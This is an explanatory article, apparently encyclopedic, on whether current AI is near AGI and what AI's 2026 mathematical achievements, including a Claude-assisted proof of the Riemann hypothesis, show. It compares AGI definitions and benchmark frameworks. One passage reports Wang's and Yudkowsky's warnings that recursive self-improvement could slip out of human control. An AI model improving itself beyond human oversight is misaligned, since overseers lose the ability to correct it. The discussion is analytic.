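# How close current AI is to artificial general intelligence, and what its success in mathematics shows

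## The argument from mathematics and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the range of intellectual work. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold and about how far current systems fall short of it. Mathematics became central to the debate in 2026, when AI systems solved a series of famous open problems. On 20 November of that year, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out over several months with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes grow rarer as numbers get larger. Bernhard Riemann connected their distribution to the points where a certain function equals zero, and his hypothesis was a guess about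 where those points lie. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open question in their field.

Two days after the announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*. Wang argued that a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back in other fields. The same day, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was already here, as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* (2026) reported. Others drew less from the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, since an AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide the work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, wrote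 that the proof might be a sign that superintelligence is close. Williams also allowed that the kind of intelligence it took may not reach far beyond mathematics and code, and that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics may still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

Wang's conclusion rests on an inference that one can call the argument from mathematics. In steps, it runs as follows:

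1. AI solves mathematical problems that the best mathematicians could not.
2. Some tasks demand more intelligence than others, so that one can rank them, and these problems stand near the top of the ranking.
3. AI therefore has the intelligence for the tasks below, and lacks only knowledge, tools and practice.
4. Developers can supply those soon.

The conclusion is that the gap is small, where "the gap" means the set of abilities that AGI requires and current systems lack.

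### The systems and how people test them

The AI in question is the large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more of it, one short fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment across an enormous body of writing, and the training program adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The model picks up grammar, facts, computer code and a good deal of mathematics this way. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a checking program or some other judge scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the numbers again to make the approaches that scored well more likely. Mathematics suits this method because its answers are right or wrong. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026)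 makes this point in explaining why models improved at mathematics so fast. People in the field call the most capable models of the day frontier models, whether or not their makers have released them.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to get models to reason at length, writing out long stretches of working before giving an answer. The time models spend on this has grown quickly. In July 2025 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a remark reprinted on Simon Willison's weblog that the company's o1 model had worked for seconds, its Deep Research tool for minutes and its newest experimental model for hours. The experimental model had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Reasoning at length costs money each time someone uses the model. When OpenAI's o3 took a set of visual puzzles in December 2024,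 each puzzle cost between $17 and thousands of dollars, according to Obsolete's *We are in a New Paradigm of AI Progress* (2024), while people solve them for $5 to $10.

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, and take many steps in a row, reading the result of each action before taking the next. Much office work needs an agent because it can seldom be done by answering a single question.

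Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A benchmark saturates when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Several mathematics benchmarks have saturated. Mint recounted that in 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55 percent on simple word problems, against 60 percent for a group of children aged nine to twelve, and that the researchers were delighted. By 2023 the same test was easy for the company's best model. In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of new problems written by experts and kept private so that the answers could not appear in training data. The best score was about 2 percent. Obsolete reported that o3 reached 25 percent a little over a month later. Famous open problems are in a sense what remains once the benchmarks saturate, and they have the advantage that no answer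 existed to leak.

They also have a drawback, since without an answer key someone must check the solution. A formal proof addresses this because it is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Alpöge's ran to 17 million lines of Lean, more than any person could read. It drew on Mathlib, a large library of results that mathematicians have already proved in Lean. A day after the proof's release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in it in a joint statement, quoted by Singal (2026) in *The Strange, Dark Tale*. In comments to The New York Times, reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned that people must still make sure a Lean proof establishes the theorem they had in mind. But the statement of a theorem is short, and people can inspect it even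 where they cannot follow the proof. So the claim that AI now solves problems beyond the best mathematicians does not depend on trusting the company that sells the AI. The remaining question is how much of the credit belongs to the mathematician.

Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) describes AGI as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, and neither term has a universally accepted threshold. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) describes superintelligence as AI that "far surpasses the cognitive abilities of the best human minds across virtually all ...". Wang's argument is about superintelligence, so anyone who accepts it must also accept that AGI is near. The reverse does not hold, because AI could reach the level of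 an ordinary professional in every field and stay there for some time.

### Wang's reasoning

Wang started from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for high-school students. In December 2024, o3 began to get nearly all the questions right. For people who had done such contests, he wrote, this was when they saw that everything was about to change. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, gave his reason: the hardest AIME problems take far more intellectual ability than most engineers and business people need in their daily tasks, so if a lack of intelligence had been preventing AI from automating those tasks, it no longer was.

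Yet o3 could not do those people's jobs. Wang attributed this to a lack of knowledge of each field, context and know-how, and to other practical constraints. He said that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", as quoted by Hindustan Times. He said developers supplied much of what was missing over the next two years, and that coding is now nearly solved and models have become strong at cybersecurity and at working as agents.

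He then applied the same reasoning one level up. The Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised, he wrote, and nothing humanity has accomplished compares with proving it. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where American physicists designed the first atomic bombs, and he said that many physicists would agree the bomb was "a homework problem" next to it. On this view, as Business Today summarised it, the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every major field are easier than the one AI has just helped to solve. What still keeps AI from greatly surpassing people everywhere is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". (Plumbing here presumably means the unglamorous work of connecting models to the data and software they need.)

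AI research is one of the easier fields on this ranking, so Wang expected models to automate all of it and become superhuman at improving themselves. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each AI builds a better one with little or no human work. According to Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* (2026), he also wrote that the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable are likely solved. He meant this as a warning. Lichtenberg reported that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and that when readers thought he was calling it inevitable, he replied that "this path is not inevitable". Wang is not a neutral observer, since Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely for AI, but he was praising a competitor's result.

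The argument relies heavily on the AIME precedent, which is weaker than it looks. Wang attributed the gains of 2025 and 2026 to know-how and practical fixes, but the models' general reasoning also improved enormously in those years, as they went from school contests to the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody can tell from that record how much of the progress in coding came from better reasoning and how much from the know-how and fixes. The fields he listed as newly conquered are also closely related. Coding, cybersecurity and agents' work at a computer all take place in software, where a program can often test whether an attempt succeeded. Success in them is little evidence that AI can teach a class or run a company.

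The atomic bomb is also an odd example for his purpose. Its physics may well be easier than the Riemann hypothesis, but the Manhattan Project employed more than a hundred thousand people, most of them to produce uranium and plutonium. That work took know-how, plumbing and experimentation, and the part of the project that could be called homework was small by comparison.

The ranking has respectable support. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Alexander Wei of OpenAI has offered something closer to a measurement, the time that top human solvers need. According to 2025 figures quoted in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*, they take about 0.1 minutes on simple word problems, 10 on AIME problems and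 100 on Olympiad problems. These times give a clear order within mathematics, but they don't show how the difficulty of a hundred minutes on an Olympiad problem compares with that of a hundred minutes spent calming an angry client, and the argument depends on such a comparison.

People have made this inference before and been disappointed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won Olympiad gold would simply be AGI, given how hard the problems are. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark. When they spoke again three years later, in Patel, *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Patel conceded that Sanderson had been right. In a December 2024 post quoted in *o3 oh my*, Brown made the more general point that people have often said a benchmark requires superintelligence and then found the model that beat it underwhelming.

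Sanderson also pointed out that arguing from mathematics to other work assumes that whatever limits AI in mathematics also limits it in office work. If a model proved the Riemann hypothesis by connecting distant fields that it had deep knowledge of, he said, that would be a great feat, but it would take a quite different ability from the one a model lacks when it edits video poorly.

Another argument for Wang's side may be better than Wang's own. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, in a comment that Willison (2025) republished, listed the obstacles he thought kept AI from doing good mathematical research on its own: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards, and lack of training data. He wrote that many of the same obstacles keep it from doing many jobs. If AI has since overcome them in mathematics, that is good evidence about whether it can do those jobs, and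 this evidence does not depend on ranking tasks by intelligence. How far AI has overcome them is less certain. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work for months, so the proof is a poor test of whether a model can plan a long project alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, drew a narrower conclusion than Wang. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted his view that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test". This covers only checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results someone can judge right or wrong quickly, cheaply and reliably. The limit did not reassure Yudkowsky, because he considers making better AI one of the things that can be tested.

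### The size of the gap and the time needed to close it

"AI is close to AGI" can mean that few abilities are missing, or that the missing ones will arrive soon. The argument from mathematics switches between these meanings. Its first three steps concern what current systems lack, and only the last concerns how long developers will take to supply it. Even if every step is true, current systems may still lack a great deal: know-how for every profession, connections to every organisation's records and experiments in every science. Wang could grant that and still be right that developers will supply it all quickly.

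Mathematics shows how fast a wide gap can close. In February 2026, the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) reported that AI systems largely remained unable to match top experts at the conceptual frontiers. It quoted Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, as saying that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap". The Indian Express's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reported that Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, had told a worried student that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'". Both descriptions were reasonable for the models they had seen. The proof came nine months later. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected one around 2035 the week before, and according to Mowshowitz, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before. These forecasts may have been wrong because AI improved faster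 than anyone expected, or because the problem was closer to what models could already do than it seemed, and the surprise alone does not show which.

Driving is the usual example of a specific skill in which AI still falls short of people. The AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out in reply to Musk that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car yet drives itself everywhere and in all conditions.

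How long a gap lasts depends on the rate of progress on each missing ability, which has little to do with how much intelligence the task requires. Developers need training data, an easy way to score attempts, and attempts that finish quickly. A model can try a proof a thousand times in parallel overnight, but a drug trial takes years however intelligent its designer is, so "experimentation" is the slowest item on Wang's short list in some fields. If AGI means matching people across the whole range of intellectual work, it will arrive only when the last missing ability does, however fast the average improves. Recursive self-improvement could speed up progress on anything that benefits from more research or computation, but it would help less with abilities that developers can test only by waiting for real-world results.

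## What counts as general intelligence

How close current AI is to AGI depends on what AGI requires, and people have used the term to mean very different things. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, which described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a person. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined the term, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The book describes AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that solve complex problems in many contexts and can learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

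These descriptions lead to different conclusions about current AI. Gubrud's implies a test in almost every kind of work that people do, so one theorem counts for very little. Goertzel's book sets no human standard but requires the ability to deal with problems that the makers never prepared the system for, and a 167-year-old open problem is an excellent example. The Riemann proof therefore supports the case for AGI more under this description than under most later ones, although whether Claude learned anything lasting from the work is a separate question.

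### AGI as something already here, or as a slogan

Peter Norvig of Stanford and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, this argument treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they were general because one could ask them to attempt almost anything. Agüera y Arcas thinks language made the models general. People who lose language through brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess, but in a language model, language and these other abilities are not cleanly separated.

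If this is what AGI means, the argument from mathematics is unnecessary, because AI was already general before the Riemann proof, at a much lower level of ability. The proof raised AI's ability in one field. With so low a threshold, however, calling a system AGI implies little about what it can do. The models of 2023 met the threshold but could not do most people's jobs.

Some executives have claimed on other grounds that AGI is here. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI, and pointed out that Claude codes about as well as the company's best engineers. That is a high level in a single occupation, which is almost the reverse of Norvig's point. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had been achieved in the sense that an AI agent could create a briefly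 popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as putting the odds at zero that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He based this partly on mathematics, saying models were solving problems that had gone unsolved for a century (Formosa Deportiva, *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*). Days earlier, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and something like "an irrelevant marketing term".

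The psychologist Alison Gopnik had called it "a very good marketing slogan" two years before, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, but her objection goes deeper than Altman's because she holds that people don't have general intelligence either. Different problems need different abilities, and these can work against each other. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason they are bad at long-term planning. If Gopnik is right, there is no single scale on which the Riemann hypothesis ranks above office work, and the argument from mathematics fails at its second step. One could still ask whether AI works as well as people do, but would have to check each kind of work separately.

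### Economic definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system has to be capable across many kinds of work and do it without a person directing each step. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor completed 65.7 percent and took 75 minutes per task. Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a set of workflows with many steps.

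These results are real progress toward the charter's standard but still some way short of it. But they are success rates on computer tasks, while "outperform" means a comparison with people who do the same work, including work away from a screen unless one decides to leave it out. "Most" is also unclear, since it could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn.

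Fletcher and Khan describe a more definite standard proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived once AI passes for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

Few people earn a living by proving theorems, so AI could meet either standard without being good at research mathematics, or excel at research mathematics and still be far from meeting either one. Under these definitions, the Riemann proof matters only as evidence of how well AI could do other jobs, which is how Wang uses it. His argument fits these definitions best because he compares the intellectual difficulty of mathematics with that of people's daily work. He still has to show that the intelligence carries over to that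 work and that know-how and autonomy will follow.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used a cruder economic definition, treating AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects such measures because the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. The profit threshold had legal consequences because the two companies' agreement gave AGI a contractual role, which has since ended. Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

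### Scoring AI against an educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues try to replace this vagueness with a number. They define AGI as AI able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To decide which abilities this covers, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The score covers ten domains worth 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI. It excludes physical skills and is not meant to predict which jobs AI can take over.

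They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
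| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

GPT-5 already scored the full 10 points in mathematics. The domain covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, worth 2 points each, and the sample questions come from school and college courses. Mathematics accounted for 6 of the 30 points by which GPT-5 beat GPT-4, but further progress in it can't raise the score. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points as one that could only pass a calculus exam. A model with perfect mathematics and no other abilities would score 10 out of 100 overall.

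Research mathematics also draws on reasoning, which is scored as a separate domain, but GPT-5 lacked only 3 points there. Some of those were for tasks such as inferring a hidden rule from feedback. Even if whatever produced the Riemann proof earned all three, GPT-5's total would rise only to 60. Under this definition, success in mathematics therefore adds almost nothing to the case that current AI is close to general intelligence.

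The score is less informative about the systems of late 2026. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their results still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would presumably score higher, but the last official figure is 57, for GPT-5, which is more than a year old. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which discusses GPT-5, named visual processing and continual learning (learning that lasts after training has ended) as the hardest remaining problems.

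### How an average can hide a disabling weakness

A later model that got full marks everywhere except in long-term memory storage, where it stayed at zero, would score 90 in total and seem nearly complete. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would have a form of amnesia, so they advise reporting the whole profile of scores along with the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) makes a similar complaint about equal weights. A system with 90 percent on speed and nothing on memory storage gets 9 points for its speed, but it may not be generally intelligent if it retains nothing from one session to the next.

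*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines the ten domain scores using generalised means, which raise each score to some power p, average the results, and then undo the power. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's overall measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 percent on this measure, compared with 58 percent on the ordinary average as Fourati calculates it, and GPT-4 scores 7 percent, compared with 27.

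The exact figures are not very reliable because they depend on an arbitrary choice. The geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny number, one millionth on a scale where full marks are 1. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. Using one thousandth instead would give about 31 percent.

Fourati also considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 percent on memory storage. Its ordinary average is just 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean is about 55 percent. If general intelligence depends on the weakest ability, AI can seem stuck far from AGI for years and then get most of the way there with a single improvement. A low geometric mean is therefore a poor guide to how long reaching AGI will take.

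A weakness that would disable a person may not disable a machine. For example, a model with no lasting memory can work from long documents and stored notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them inefficient and brittle, especially for work that builds up over days or weeks. Whichever average is used, only testing can show how well these workarounds perform in practice.

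### Levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, is one of two frameworks from Google DeepMind. It places systems on a grid according to whether they are narrow or general and which of six levels their performance reaches: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman. In the version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a virtuoso system performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a superhuman one outperforms everybody. That version lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as virtuoso narrow AI.

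ChatGPT and Gemini rated only "emerging" as general systems, which Scientific American explained as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. That rating is now old, and updating it would take judgment, because the paper did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must master to count as general. The Riemann proof does not establish a model's general level, because on the grid the same model can be superhuman in a narrow field and only emerging as a general system.

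In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Morris, proposed a way to fill in the missing tests. They divide cognition into perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same private tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. They would then work out what share of these adults the system beats on each faculty.

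The result is a profile with ten entries instead of a single score. A system below the median of the human sample on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. Mathematics is not a separate faculty, and once a system beats everyone in the sample at reasoning, proving harder theorems cannot improve its profile. It is unknown where current systems stand, because the paper profiles only three imaginary ones. Burnell and colleagues write that good tests are missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so finding out will require new tests.

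Legg has separately described two thresholds for AGI, as The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically can. To meet Legg's test for it, a system must pass a broad set of such tasks, and then teams of people with full access to the system must search for months without finding a weak point. One ordinary task that it reliably fails would show that it is not yet minimal AGI, whatever theorems it has proved. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony.

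Great mathematics matters most directly to the higher threshold, because exceptional work is part of its definition. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used a definition of this kind in January 2026, when he said that AGI must have "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He included physical skills and the highest human creativity, such as producing a new theory of physics, a new genre of art, or a "breakthrough conjecture", which he considers much harder than solving one. He added that it did not matter how many Erdős problems AI solved (the mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions), because today's systems were "nowhere near". Marcus (2026) transcribed and endorsed these remarks in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.

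The Riemann hypothesis is far more important than most of those questions, and helping to prove it must count for something under a definition based on the best human minds. But Riemann came up with the conjecture. Hassabis has also proposed a test that would separate proving a conjecture from coming up with a new idea, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Researchers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

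### Intelligence as the ability to learn

The definitions so far all concern what a system can do, which the AI researcher François Chollet thinks is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what a system knows at the start, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the new tasks differ from what it has practised. If two people with the same background each play chess for fifty hours and one ends up much stronger, that person is by this definition the more intelligent within the scope of chess. Someone who has played for ten thousand hours may beat them both without being more intelligent than either. Developers can similarly produce skill in a system by training it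 on enough data, so skill alone shows little about intelligence.

Under this definition, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis provides only part of what is needed to measure a model's intelligence. The generalisation difficulty was enormous, because no one had a solution to copy. But the definition divides the achievement by the model's prior knowledge and practice, and the model had absorbed a large part of the world's written mathematics and practised on a huge number of problems. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason better despite having read far less. Success in mathematics could not show that current models are like this unless one also knew how little they needed to achieve it. Chollet's own approach was to build the ARC-AGI tests, which are puzzles that demand little prior knowledge. Astra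 scored 99.9 percent on the third version with a setup adapted to it, and even then ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, said that this did not prove AGI.

TsviBT, a writer on AI risk, has a definition that is even harder to test. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, AGI means something that affects the world on a large scale in the way that humanity does: "you figure out how to figure stuff out", use those methods to learn much more, and then use that knowledge to build powerful things. This definition depends on where new methods and ideas come from, which TsviBT warns against inferring from performance. If a person talks sensibly about an abstract branch of mathematics, one can assume that they have an intuitive grasp of the objects and could recognise them in a new setting. TsviBT holds that this inference does not work for language models,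 because developers optimise them for short, easily scored tasks with plenty of examples.

TsviBT wrote this warning years before the Riemann proof. The proof was neither short nor copied from examples, which weakens part of the warning. Part of it still applies, because the proof was extremely easy to score once someone had written it in Lean. The proof would be strong evidence of general intelligence under this definition if Claude invented methods or concepts that mathematicians could use elsewhere, and much weaker evidence if Claude searched very well among existing methods.

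### Does ability in mathematics predict other abilities?

The argument from mathematics is strongest if intelligence is one general capacity, because a system with enough of it to resolve the Riemann hypothesis would then have enough for almost anything. There is evidence for something like this in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. The general factor, or *g*, is the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of this variation. It also predicts success at school and at work, and different sets of tests produce almost the same factor.

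Psychologists disagree about why scores on different tests correlate. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that scores would correlate without any single underlying capacity if every test drew on many small mental processes and any two tests shared some of them. A more recent theory is that abilities help each other grow, as when reading builds vocabulary that later makes reasoning easier. In these last two accounts, *g* summarizes the scores but does not cause them. If either is right, an expert mathematician's talent extends to other work only to the extent that the work uses the same processes or the person's abilities grew together, and neither condition necessarily holds for a machine.

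Language models also have a general factor, and it appears to be stronger. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which one factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in benchmark results and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer got 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding.

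Much of this correlation could come from how people build models. Newer models are larger and better at everything, so scores will be correlated in any collection of old and new models, just as shoe size is correlated with spelling ability among pupils of different ages. The models also learn from overlapping text, and their developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

Krakauer therefore split the models by release date and used four benchmarks that were available throughout. Among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, the general factor explained 92 percent of the variation. Among four released from September 2024 onwards, after developers had begun training models to reason at length, it explained 64 percent, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43. A second factor seemed to appear, separating long searches for an answer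 from breadth of recall. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. With only four models, the leading factor must explain at least a third of the variation whatever their scores.

If the drop is real, it greatly weakens Wang's inference. With a correlation of 0.90, the best simple prediction for a model three standard deviations above average at mathematics is that it will be 2.7 standard deviations above average at another task. With a correlation of 0.43, the prediction is only 1.3. The training that made models so good at mathematics may have made their mathematical performance a worse guide to their other abilities.

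Even a perfect correlation would not show how models compare with people. The best model at mathematics would also be the best at planning a project, for example, but it might still plan worse than an ordinary manager. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also points out that the benchmarks in these studies overlap heavily in what they measure. Most of their questions have checkable answers. A general factor drawn from such tests reveals little about abilities that none of them measures, including several that GPT-5 lacked.

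## What AI has proved in mathematics

The argument from mathematics starts with the claim that AI solves mathematical problems that the best mathematicians could not. Benchmarks cannot establish this, because someone already knows the answers. The same is true of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are of a kind that teenagers solve every year. OpenAI's experimental model reached gold-medal standard there, a remarkable result for a language model, by solving five of the six problems for 35 points out of 42. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model worked under contest rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no internet or other tools, and that three former Olympiad winners graded its written proofs independently.

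Research problems came next, and at first people did much of the work. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at UCLA, took up a question from 1983 about Yurii Nesterov's method for finding the lowest point of a function. Nobody had been able to prove that the method always settles on that point instead of circling it forever. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs that contained correct and useful steps, which he picked out and fed back with new prompts. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours and a full proof a few days later.

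The same month, an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge guarded against this by using ten research questions unlikely to have appeared in any training data. Entrants had a week, and their models solved more than half of the questions, with varying amounts of human help.

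### The summer of 2026

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points on a flat plane can lie exactly one unit apart as the number of points grows. He believed that mathematicians already knew essentially the best arrangement. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved him wrong. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that have more such pairs, by a factor that grows as a power of the number of points. Reportedly, OpenAI had not built the model for this problem and the model worked on its own. People rewrote the proof for clarity, and outside mathematicians checked it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as both simple to explain and mathematically deep. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, had said in January that the models were at about the level of a contest problem.

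Publicly available models settled two more conjectures in July. The first, the "cycle double cover" conjecture, is about 50 years old. It applies to any network that stays connected when any single link is removed, and holds that one can always choose a set of loops that together run along every link exactly twice. According to Alberto (2026), who writes about AI and culture, someone told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to spend at least eight hours on the conjecture before giving up, and the model returned a proof after one hour.

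The second was the Jacobian conjecture, which is 87 years old. It concerns rules that move every point of a space to a new position using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a rule changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial rule can always undo it. On 19 July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a rule that meets this condition but that no polynomial rule can undo. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* credits Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem, and reports that several mathematicians verified the result independently. Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had found its example by brute force.

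On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 of computing. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

### Navier-Stokes and the October release

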